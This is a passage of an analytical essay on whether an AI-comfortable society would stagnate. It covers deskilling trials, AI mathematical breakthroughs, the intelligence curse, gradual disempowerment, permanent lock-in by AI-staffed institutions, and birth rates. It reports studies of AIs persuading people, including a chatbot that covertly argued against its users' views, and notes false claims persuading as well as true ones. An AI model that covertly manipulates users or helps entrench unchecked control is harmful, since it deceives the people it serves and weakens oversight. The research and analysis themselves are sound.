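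| Liu and colleagues, fractions | 305 adults | Solved 57% of problems against 74%, and skipped 20% against 11% |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions again | 585 adults | Solved 71% against 77%, and skipped 10% against 7% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 adults | Solved 76% against 89%, and skipped 8% against 1% |

The first fractions experiment was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed weak participants who had worked alone but kept weak ones who had copied the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they screened everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in how often participants skipped problems in that experiment could have been due to chance.

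The loss also varied with what people asked the AI for. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people later solved 65% of problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who had no AI. People chose how to use the AI, so some other difference between the two groups may explain the gap, but they had scored about the same on the initial test.

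Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people think a problem should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. Each answer would then make it a little harder to do without the next. If so, the loop that Grey and Segerie describe could begin within 15 minutes, though nobody knows how far it would go.

These trials provide little evidence of permanent loss. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, and some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed that their helper had gone. The study of programming students tested them twice. Right after the session, 24% of the AI group couldn't recall any line of code they had submitted, and at the second test 41% couldn't, while the figure for the others stayed at 4%. But the AI group had spent only about half as long on one of the tasks, and people can forget a line of code without forgetting how to program.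 The trials mostly show people failing to learn something rather than losing a skill they had. That is enough for Russell's argument, because a skill can die out if new people don't learn it.

AI can also teach people well. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes another trial, in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI coached them. They improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures. In the school trial, a version of the tutor designed to guide students instead of giving answers did less harm. So a society could have AI that makes people more capable if people chose to use it that way, though most of the participants in the fractions experiment didn't.

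Everyone in these trials still lived in a world where knowledge is rewarded, and the developers still needed to be able to program at work. Nobody has yet tested what people learn when they'll never need to use it. Economists have found mental decline among early retirees, but that is only suggestive evidence.

### The plateau that didn't last

In the go-gently story, the cleverest 4% of people stay ahead of the best models, so at least a few people have a good reason to keep learning. The AI can barely do AI research, and it makes bad mistakes and wastes enormous amounts of computing power. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues suggest that human geniuses may be close to the maximum intelligence possible for a system on the scale of a brain.

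Early in 2026, some excellent mathematicians also thought AI couldn't do their work. In February, Computational Complexity (2026), a theoretical computer science blog, quoted Martin Hairer, a Fields Medalist, who called mathematics "quite 'safe'". He hadn't seen a language model come up with a genuinely new idea. The blog didn't disagree, but it warned that this could change quickly.

In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called arguably the best-known problem in discrete geometry. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In September an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases, and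 in October the company released more than 700 further solutions. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s.

AI is also taking on more of the work of AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

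Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues were partly right about the cost. Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, a Hindi news report, says that OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. That is roughly a century of work for a single agent. But OpenAI could afford it, so the cost did not protect human mathematicians.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof and the work needs no laboratory. Physics and biology need experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. Even so, the idea that a few per cent of people will stay ahead of AI at the frontier is already wrong for mathematics, and it is becoming wrong for AI research too.

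This removes the main reason for technological stagnation in the story. Its people never master physics because machines can't do it and human geniuses don't try. If machines can do it, physics may well advance without the geniuses. AI that keeps improving might also lead to superintelligence, and then to a very different future from the one in the story. Human stagnation, however, becomes easier to believe. The story's brilliant people gave up while they were still better than the machines, but someone who expects a machine to solve their problem within days has a much more obvious reason to give up.

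### Young mathematicians

For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), all at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Just under 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Only 9% said they had become more likely to stay, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. Aaj Tak reports that 76.5% felt less motivated to do research and 54.8% didn't enjoy using AI for it. Almost all of them responded before OpenAI released its 700 solutions on 6 October, and long before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved.

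The 70% figure sounds worse than it is, because a student whose chance of staying dropped from 90% to 85% counts the same as one who has already decided to leave. The survey also spread through email lists and group chats, where worried people may have been more likely to answer, and Brandenberger and colleagues describe it as informal. Young scientists change their plans for other reasons too. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) reported that in March 2025, amid uncertainty over government funding, a third of American biomedical researchers who had planned an academic career no longer did.

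The respondents' reasons matter more for the go-gently scenario than the percentages do. Many feared for their jobs, and one imagined a university administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI credits and a postdoc costing $40,000 a year. A generous UBI would remove much of that fear, and people living on it without a job could do mathematics all day.

A UBI wouldn't solve the problems some other respondents described. One had turned away from at least two projects because they might spend months on a problem only for AI to solve it. Another worried about losing the motivation for long-term projects. A third had begun asking AI to explain difficult arguments, and found it harder each time to work through the next one alone. Some of these mathematicians seem to be experiencing an early form of what Grey and Segerie call "ikigai risk", from a Japanese word for life's purpose. The term describes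 a future in which people are safe and comfortable but machines are better at everything that gave their lives meaning.

One respondent made almost exactly Russell's argument. This person thought that even an AI that could answer any mathematical question would reduce human understanding in the long run, because fewer people would choose to study mathematics. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* describes an open letter from September in which twenty-five leading mathematicians made a similar point. They wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that if nobody is willing to develop the machines' ideas, people will stop passing mathematics on to one another.

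But AI has made some mathematicians more ambitious. One respondent found unsolved problems less daunting because AI always gave them somewhere to start, though they had missed obvious ideas that AI didn't suggest. Another was working on several projects at once and getting more done, but felt gloomier because AI might soon take over the parts of the work they still did. A third was quite relaxed, saying, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

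In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI a fantastic tool for someone at his career stage. He has used it to prove new theorems and write new software. In July, Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in Philadelphia and found many of them optimistic about their own work. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, pays $200 a month for an AI system and feels more motivated when using it. He works out what a project is about and which methods to use, then has the AI fill in the details.

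Two winners of that summer's Fields Medals disagreed about how long such a partnership could last. Yu Deng expected people to keep supplying the new theories while AI did the technical work. Jacob Tsimerman expected AI to surpass mathematicians very soon at the work they currently do, and that autumn's results fit his forecast better. Still, he took on another hard problem, one he considered more urgent, by joining OpenAI's safety team.

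### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess players have lived with superior machines for much longer. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free program on a phone would now beat any grandmaster. People kept playing. Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, helped by the pandemic and a popular television drama, *The Queen's Gambit*. The best players also kept working at the game. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating in the game's history in 2014, and professionals spend much of their time studying with chess programs and borrowing ideas from them.

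Being surpassed by AI can discourage experts. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost a match to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, saying that even the world's best player would now rank below a machine.

Chess is good evidence that people will work for years at something a machine does better, even with no practical need to, but it's a weaker guide to what will happen to discovery. Every game of chess is new, and tournaments ban computer help, so people still have games to play however good machines get. A theorem only needs to be proved once. After AI has proved it, a person can still find another proof for pleasure, but can't be the first to know the result. Chess players also have an audience that wants to watch people play, while hardly anyone pays to watch mathematicians work. Mathematics could still survive as a difficult pastime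 with contests, clubs and stars, as chess has. The people doing it would work hard but add nothing to human knowledge, so this would still be human stagnation in the strict sense.

### Who asks the questions

People might go on directing research that machines carry out, as Baker and Neckrasov do now, and still add to knowledge by deciding what to find out. To do this well, they'd need to know which questions are worth asking and whether an answer makes sense, and people who let AI answer everything may never learn that. Chess gives some reason to doubt that people would keep contributing. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person and a program together could beat a program alone, but the person contributed less as the programs improved. Choosing a question isn't quite like choosing a move, though, because a machine can't easily be better than people at knowing what they are curious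 about. The arrangement would fail if people stopped being curious, which is what Rousse fears.

People might instead watch while machines choose the problems as well as solve them. Technology would advance quickly, but people would no longer contribute to it. They would read about the results or try to understand them. Brandenberger and colleagues asked their respondents whether they would still want a career in mathematics if the main creative task became "proof digestion", which means explaining a proof until the wider community understands it. One respondent doubted that anybody would fund this on a large scale. Another thought the end of publish-or-perish would improve teaching and writing. In the story's 2035, most medical research already runs without human direction, and patients benefit whether or not they understand it.

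The third possibility is that machines could do the research but nobody wants it done. Technology would then stagnate because people had. After the results of 2026, this is the most likely way the story's ending could still come about, with physics unfinished and the stars out of reach. It requires nearly everyone with access to capable AI to lose interest, and no AI to do the research unasked. That's hard to imagine in mathematics, because as computing gets cheaper, a single curious person could order a century of an agent's work. A particle collider would take more land, metal and energy than any hobbyist has, so building one would depend on what the people who control the machines want, as would space travel.

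## Could a comfortable society become permanently static?

In the go-gently story, a small group of company owners and politicians controls the machines in 2035, and nobody seriously challenges them. They have been paying the UBI for only six years by then. If their order collapsed a few years later, humanity would have lost a decade or two, so the scenario matters much more if the order can last.

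Rudolf Laine, who writes online as L Rudolf L, argued in an influential December 2024 essay, "Capital, AGI, and human ambition", that a comfortable society could become permanently static. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), published the following April, revised the essay and built a larger theory on it.

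### Money instead of people

Laine begins by distinguishing labour from capital. Labour is people's mental and physical effort. Capital is what people have built for producing things, such as factories, data centres and software, along with the money that buys it. A company now needs both. But if software can do an accountant's work, the company can buy more software instead of hiring another accountant. Once that is true of nearly every job, what people own will matter far more than what they can do.

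Money will also buy results more reliably. Today even very rich people struggle to hire exceptional talent, because it is scarce, they often can't recognise it, and the people who have it tend to care about something besides money. One of Laine's original examples was Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which started two years before SpaceX and had much more funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. With AI, people can have as many copies of the best researcher as they can pay to run, and the copies won't leave to pursue their own vision.

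That makes it harder for outsiders to rise, which matters to Drago and Laine because people who already have power seldom want to change much. An investor who now backs a talented founder could instead pay AIs to run hundreds of start-ups. In April 2025, Drago and Laine thought human achievement in the hard sciences might end within a few years, a forecast that was bold then but looks much less so after this year's results in mathematics. Thinkers like Keynes changed the world partly because genius was rare, and with AI it no longer will be. Politics will probably remain the most open route, since most people want a human being to govern them and politicians write the rules.

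Governments would also lose a reason to invest in their citizens. A state gains much more from good schools, honest courts and healthy workers when its revenue comes from taxes on people's work than when it comes from taxes on AI companies. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that keeps many people poor in countries rich in oil or minerals. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of the state's revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

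The best outcome Drago and Laine expect by default is a society like Norway, but richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static". Everyone would live well, but the only ambitions left would be local social and political ones. A family's standing would depend on what its ancestors owned, or whom they knew, when machines took over the work. Drago and Laine doubt that voters would undo this, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes all large past reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and plague.

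Laine's static Norway differs somewhat from the go-gently story, in which OpenConnection's users have stopped wanting to do anything great. People in Laine's Norway may still badly want to, but nobody with resources needs them. The two conditions would probably reinforce each other, because few people work toward something they can't achieve. But Laine's argument is mainly about who holds power, and a society where that never changes can still build a great deal, including a city on Mars if the ruling families want to pay for one.

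About a year after the essay appeared, Laine complained that many readers had taken it as advice to save money or as a protest against inequality, when he had meant to write about power, ambition and progress. He also added an argument that the longer a society keeps the same rules, the better its members get at exploiting them. In the past, a society that declined in this way eventually collapsed or was open to conquest, and new people brought new rules. An AI-run economy might keep such a society going indefinitely, however badly its culture decayed.

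Laine admitted that he had no general theory of why locked-in futures bother him so much. He also couldn't say what makes a culture alive, or how far modern states came to treat people well because doing so made the states stronger. If that was the main reason, then people in the go-gently story are as likely to lose their comfort as their ambition.

### Why keep anyone comfortable?

If the owners of the machines don't need other people, they have no obvious reason to send them $1,000 a month. Drago and Laine expect states to cut public spending and most people to depend, at best, on charity. So the reason the order in the story might last is also a reason to think it wouldn't be comfortable.

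Some oil states have used their revenue to improve most people's lives, and others have not. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s. Between 1995 and 2014, each was ruled by a single autocrat and earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

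Eibl and Hertog think rulers like these spend on welfare when they believe it will help them stay in power. Sultan Qaboos of Oman had good reason to believe this, since he came to power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion. AI soldiers and police would make rulers safer and so reduce their need to buy loyalty. The scenario, however, requires rulers who are secure enough to last and who stay generous even when they don't fear losing power.

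Norway is the hopeful case. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. The country had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and research cited by Drago and Laine suggests that having such institutions first is what matters. Most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The United States might do reasonably well on that evidence. But Norwegians went on working, paying taxes and serving in the army, so Norway isn't evidence of how a democracy would treat citizens it no longer needed for these things.

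In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without a coup or robot uprising. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today because all three depend on people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. That dependence fades as companies and governments replace people with AI to keep up with competitors. People still vote and shop, but their choices have less and less influence on what governments and companies do.

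They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, perhaps on a UBI, while their share of wealth and influence shrinks towards nothing. This is very close to the go-gently ending. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford the basics even though the economy is enormous. Which outcome occurs depends largely on whether those who control the wealth keep sharing it. They also think redistribution by the state moves the problem, because a government that pays everyone's income gains power over its citizens just as it stops needing their taxes.

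### What comfort would cost

Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues answer that comfort has become cheap and that enough powerful people object to letting everyone else die. The first claim is easy to check. The United States has about 270 million adults, so giving each of them $12,000 a year would cost around $3.2 trillion, roughly a tenth of the country's annual output of a little over $30 trillion. After ten years of 20% annual growth, the economy would be 6.2 times as large, and the same payment would take about 1.7% of it.

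The result depends almost entirely on the growth rate. At 2% a year, which is closer to what Americans are used to, the payment would still take more than 8% of GDP after a decade. This calculation also leaves out the story's extra money for children. Paying every adult a more comfortable $40,000 would take about a third of present GDP, but that share would fall below 6% after ten years of 20% annual growth.

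These percentages fall only because the payment rises with prices and not with the economy. People on the UBI would be no poorer after ten years, but they would be relatively disempowered, because their income would have shrunk to a sixth of its original size relative to the economy.

Some necessities might also become too expensive. Twenty per cent growth would come from factories and data centres that need land, energy and raw materials, which people also need. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which AI companies outbid people for these resources. Thinking would be cheap in that economy, so entertainment in virtual worlds might be abundant while some necessities were scarce. A UBI of $1,000 a month could then buy unlimited OpenConnection but not enough heating. Adjusting the payment for average prices wouldn't fully solve this if entertainment got cheaper while food and rent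 got more expensive.

A low cost also doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay it. In 1970 most rich countries accepted a United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, and only a handful have ever met it. The people who would have received the money had no votes in the countries that promised it. Laine once calculated that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, their fortunes would have to double about 16 times before the gifts could reach $500,000 for every person on Earth. At 20% growth a year, that would take about sixty years. Ending poverty would then be trivially easy for anyone who wanted to do it.

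I think cheapness therefore does most of its work in combination with votes or conscience.

A government that wants to look after its people, or has to please them, will find it easy to provide for them, but a government with neither motive will hardly notice the saving.

### How an order could last for ever

Regimes usually end because rulers die, heirs want something different, soldiers refuse orders or neighbours invade. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI could remove most of these causes.

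The argument relies on computers being able to copy digital information exactly. A government's founders could store a detailed account of their aims, or whole AI systems that understood those aims, in many places at once. Error-correcting codes, which add enough spare information to repair damaged data, would keep the copies identical for as long as someone replaced the hardware. If officials faced a question the founders had never considered, they could run a stored AI and ask what the founders would have wanted. AIs with the same aims could also staff the army, the police and the courts. If one AI's aims began to change, the others could replace it with a fresh copy.

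Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that such an institution could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. But they said this would require most of the world's economic and military powers to agree to set it up and let it defend itself. Its builders would also need to make AI that reliably did what they intended, which nobody yet knows how to do.

Even then, this shows only that somebody could make an order permanent, and nobody in the go-gently story tries to. Permanent power would also lead to permanent stagnation only if the people who held it wanted stagnation or didn't mind it. A government that wanted to settle the galaxy could lock in that goal just as firmly.

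A less deliberate version seems more likely. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even dictators have needed human police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines do that work, and can also predict a protest before it happens, people lose their last means of resisting. Treatments for ageing, which are close in the story by 2035, would let the same few people stay in charge for a very long time. That could make a political order last for centuries without anyone planning it, though quarrels, invasions or changes of mind could still disrupt it.

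### Could rulers manage opinion?

Rulers who could persuade people to be content would need less force. In the story, personalised AI advertising helps Vance win the presidency, and OpenConnection later carries what Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues call propaganda. Two experiments from 2026 suggest very different answers about how well such persuasion might work.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. They moved opinion by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, while the AIs moved it by about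 13. When debaters returned after eight hours of training with the AI that had beaten them, the AI still moved opinion 4 points more than they did.

AI won mostly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 claims and only tied with them. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

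But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the shift in opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is still impressive for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The effect of the human persuaders had disappeared.

Those participants had agreed to sit through an argument, but *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to what a company could do to its own users. The researchers gave some of the 3,160 people in the study a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

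Repetition might make up for some of this weakness. Suppose a chatbot shifted opinion by one point every eight weeks, and each shift faded about as quickly as the ones Hackenburg and colleagues measured. About 70% of a shift would remain after each eight weeks, so the total would level off at a little over three points. This estimate is very rough because it combines two experiments on different questions. A three-point shift can decide a close election, but it wouldn't make the people of a country accept a life they hated.

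Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for evidence that AI persuasion has effects outside experiments and found none, although every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks it may be difficult to turn this ability into real influence. The obvious reason is that few people choose to spend 14 minutes hearing why they're wrong. Someone who spends all day with an AI companion might listen to it for much longer, and neither experiment tested advice from a companion that people trusted.

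Whoever owns the AI also has an advantage that better arguments can't overcome. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a supplier could decide which positions its models will argue for, which is roughly what ShutAI does to Vance's opponent in the story. If both sides had equally persuasive AI, the effects might largely cancel out, so control over who can use it could matter more than how persuasive it is. A ruling group might not need to change many minds if most people weren't paying attention.

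### Would anyone still pay for human work?

Laine's argument weakens if people keep some economic power. The best reason to think they might is that some goods are worth more because a person provides them. For example, even if a robot could play the violin perfectly, some listeners would still pay to hear a human. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) examines this reason. The essay is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

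A small preference of this kind can have surprisingly large effects. Forethought uses an example in which a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human work they enjoy. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human work only one. But each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before, and prices follow what one more unit is worth. Spending is therefore proportional to 10Ke^−K on machine-made goods and Le^−L on human work.

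If L stays at 1, because the number of people is limited, and machines produce more, the share of spending that goes to human work rises. It is about 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and nearly 99% when K is 10. By then, machine-made products are so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing, and people spend nearly all their money on musicians, athletes and waiters.

Forethought nevertheless concludes that labour's share of income will probably fall towards zero. Other things will stay scarce too, including land and natural beaches. Opposing armies and lawyers will use any amount of machinery, because each side wants more than the other. Enjoying human work, such as a concert, also takes time that people could spend on the astonishing entertainment machines can offer by then. If OpenConnection is as good as the story describes, its users may not want to hear a human violinist even for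 free.

Machines will also keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia a thousand years ago could have used the same formula to predict that people would eventually own enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their money on songs. Instead, people invented cars and telephones. Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth now because companies kept inventing other drinks, not because people stopped liking it.

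Forethought thinks wages could well rise in absolute terms even as their share of income falls, since people could do as much as before and there would be far more wealth to pay them with. Many people might then live comfortably on what they earn, which would be less fragile than relying on government payments. They would still have little influence over the economy, because their combined pay would be a tiny fraction of it. A few star performers might also earn most of that pay.

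### Voters, states and rich rivals

Retired people show that a group can do little paid work and still do well politically. America's Social Security pensions cost about 5% of GDP, and politicians are afraid to cut them. If most adults lived on a UBI, they would be the largest interest group in history, with plenty of time to campaign. Laine considers democracy the best protection people have, though he notes that only about 13% of people live in a liberal democracy. However, pensioners have an ally in workers, nearly all of whom expect to be old one day. People on a UBI would lack such an ally, because hardly any owner of a robot factory expects to live on $1,000 a month.

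In a democracy, a majority that depends on a monthly payment has good reason to defend it, but no particular reason to fund a particle collider. Democracy therefore makes the scenario's comfort more believable but does little to make its stagnation less believable.

Rivalry between states makes worldwide technological stagnation unlikely while serious rivals remain, because a country that stopped improving its technology would risk falling under the power of one that hadn't. But Drago and Laine warn that, under the same pressure, a state taxing its AI companies to fund a UBI could fall behind states that don't. This handicap seems bearable at 1.7% of GDP but might not be at 10%. A war could also end the whole arrangement. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), several accounts, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, assume AI will keep improving without interruption while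 people slowly lose influence, but a war between AI powers would be a large interruption.

The owners would have rivals at home too, and even if none of them dared to attempt a coup, they could compete in other ways. Forethought expects wealth to concentrate among people who compete by owning impressive things that also make money, such as sports teams and rocket companies. It suggests that Elon Musk founded SpaceX and Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin partly in this spirit. Such competition is hard to reconcile with a future in which nobody goes to space. With robots to build the rockets, two billionaires who each wanted to reach Mars first would be enough to prevent that future.

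## Would a minority that wants children or expansion end the stagnation?

Two billionaires racing each other would be enough to get humanity to Mars, though they are a very small minority. People with much less money could also disrupt the scenario, some just by having children. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues describe what most people do in 2035, but a population's distant future depends on those who have children. If one person in a hundred finds OpenConnection dull, or belongs to a church that bans it, the descendants of that 1% could eventually outnumber everyone else's.

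Perhaps the most serious objection to the scenario is that a minority that wants children or expansion would end the stagnation. The commenter who expected religious families to grow exponentially was raising this objection. Lenthall-Cleary or a colleague replied that luddites and people with a fairly strong wish for a real family might indeed hold out, and the objection requires little more than that.

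### Eight billion people and one per cent

A population stays steady at a TFR of about 2.1, slightly above two because some children die young and slightly more boys than girls are born. At the story's TFR of 0.1, each generation is about a twentieth the size of the one before. If the women in a group have an average of F children each, and a share r of those children stay in the group as adults, the group grows when r × F is more than about 2.

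Suppose the world has 8 billion people, and 1% of them belong to a group with F = 4. Everyone else has a TFR of 0.1, including anyone who leaves the group. The table counts one generation at a time.

| Generation | Majority, if the group keeps all its children | Group | Majority, if the group keeps half | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 7.92 billion | 80 million | 7.92 billion | 80 million |
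| 1 | 396 million | 160 million | 476 million | 80 million |
| 2 | 20 million | 320 million | 104 million | 80 million |
| 3 | 1 million | 640 million | 85 million | 80 million |
| 4 | 50,000 | 1.28 billion | 84 million | 80 million |

If all the group's children stay in it, the group outnumbers the majority by the second generation. The world's population falls to about 340 million, roughly what it was a thousand years ago, then passes 8 billion again in the seventh generation, about two centuries from now.

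If half the children leave, r × F is exactly 2 and the group stays the same size. The world population settles at about 164 million. Slightly more than half belong to the contented majority, and nearly all of that majority grew up in the group and left. The stagnation continues on a much smaller scale because people keep leaving the group to join the majority. With the more accurate threshold of 2.1, both the group and the majority would shrink by about 5% a generation.

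The story's national average of 0.1 children per woman is compatible with a minority that wants children. Up to 2.5% of women could have four children each if nobody else had any.

Either way, the world goes through a period with few people in it. Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, warn that a small population could die out from a threat that a larger one would survive. Another danger is that fewer people produce fewer new ideas and economies stagnate as a result, an argument from a 2022 paper by the economist Charles Jones that the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) mentions. This is less of a concern if machines produce the new ideas.

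### How low are birth rates now?

No country's total fertility rate (TFR) is anywhere near 0.1. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) puts the world's TFR at 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990, with more than half of all countries below 2.1. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think global fertility probably fell below the replacement rate this year. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

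Singapore's TFR fell to 0.87 in 2025. South Korea's rose from a record low of 0.72 in 2023 to 0.80 in 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *Can Korea's birth rebound close its demographic gap?* At 0.72, each generation is about a third the size of the last, but the rate is still seven times the story's.

Forecasts for the next decade or so look nothing like the story either. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) uses a neural network to project birth rates to 2038. For the 44 countries and territories that had a total fertility rate below 1.5 in 2023, it projects a modest rise on average, though all of them stay below 1.5. The UN expects nine of them to rise back above 1.5. But neither forecast allows for a product like OpenConnection.

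### Do phones reduce births?

The American birth rate began a long fall after 2007. Many people suspect phones because Apple launched the iPhone that year, but a severe recession began then too. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick considered income, housing, childcare, women's education and urbanisation, and found that none explains the worldwide pattern. They suggest that modern life in general makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

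Studies have found that internet access lowers births in some groups and raises them in others. *Offline Effects of Online Connecting* (Melanie Guldi and Chris Herbst, 2017) estimated that broadband explained at least 7% of the fall in American teenage births between 1999 and 2007. But *Does Broadband Internet Affect Fertility?* (Francesco Billari, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella, 2019) found that fast connections in Germany raised births among highly educated women, probably by making it easier to combine work with children. AI companions are too new, and have too few regular users, to have had much effect on any country's births.

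Birth rates in two populations suggest that screens alone don't determine whether people have children. Nearly everyone in South Korea has a smartphone, yet the total fertility rate there reached 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Births jump 14.3 percent this year, Korea's fastest growth rate on record* attributes the rise in births to more marriages, more people in their thirties and warmer attitudes to having children. In Israel, 94% of Jews outside the ultra-Orthodox community regularly use the internet, and women in this group have 2.2 children on average. Neither population has faced AI partners designed to please each user, so these cases don't rule out a much larger effect from AI companions.

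The second commenter under the scenario thought people would have more children once they had enough time and money. In Singapore, births are still falling even though the government has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood in the 2026 financial year, which suggests that money alone does little. But parents there still have jobs, so this doesn't show what would happen if they also had enough time.

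### The Amish and the Haredim

The Amish are a Christian community in North America who travel by horse and buggy and limit their use of modern technology. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that their population was 421,200 in June, 32% more than in 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults. That makes r × F about 4.3, so the population should roughly double each generation, and it does double about every 20 years. At that pace it would reach 8 billion in under three centuries, but the Amish would run out of farmland long before then.

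The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are growing even faster in Israel. They number about 1.45 million, up from 750,000 in 2009, and Haredi women have 6.5 children on average (Cahaner and Malach, *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel*, 2025). The best figures on who leaves come from Out for Change, an organisation that helps former Haredim. It found that 12.5% of people born between 1997 and 2001 and raised in Haredi homes no longer call themselves Haredi (Tercatin, *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious*). On those figures, r × F is about 5.7.

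If family sizes stayed the same, the Amish would therefore have to lose nearly 60% of their children before they stopped growing, and the Haredim nearly 70%.

Haredi fertility and retention are both falling, though. The TFR was 7.5 twenty years ago, and only about 7.5% of those born between the 1960s and the early 1980s left. The Israel Democracy Institute found that among younger people, leaving was ten times as common as joining. If the TFR kept falling by one child every 18 years, it would reach 2.1 in about 80 years. By then there would be many millions of Haredim, but they would no longer have high fertility.

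### Do children copy their parents?

The objection holds only if children from large families also want large families. In ordinary families this effect is weak. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* finds that people have about 4% more children for each extra sibling they have. At that rate, someone with five siblings would have about a sixth more children than someone with one.

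Even a weak effect can add up over generations. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, built it into the UN's forecasting method. Their formula for the change in the birth rate over a generation is

Δf = h² (θ − f),

where f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the average size of the family that a child grows up in, and h² is heritability, the share of the differences between people that comes from their genes. θ is always at least as large as f, because large families contain more children and childless people contribute none. With the distribution of family sizes that Collins and Page assume, the gap is exactly one child. Twin and family studies mostly put h² between 0.2 and 0.4. They use 0.3, so the birth rate rises by 0.3 children per woman each generation. On that basis they projected a world TFR of 2.21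 at the end of the century, compared with 1.82 without inheritance.

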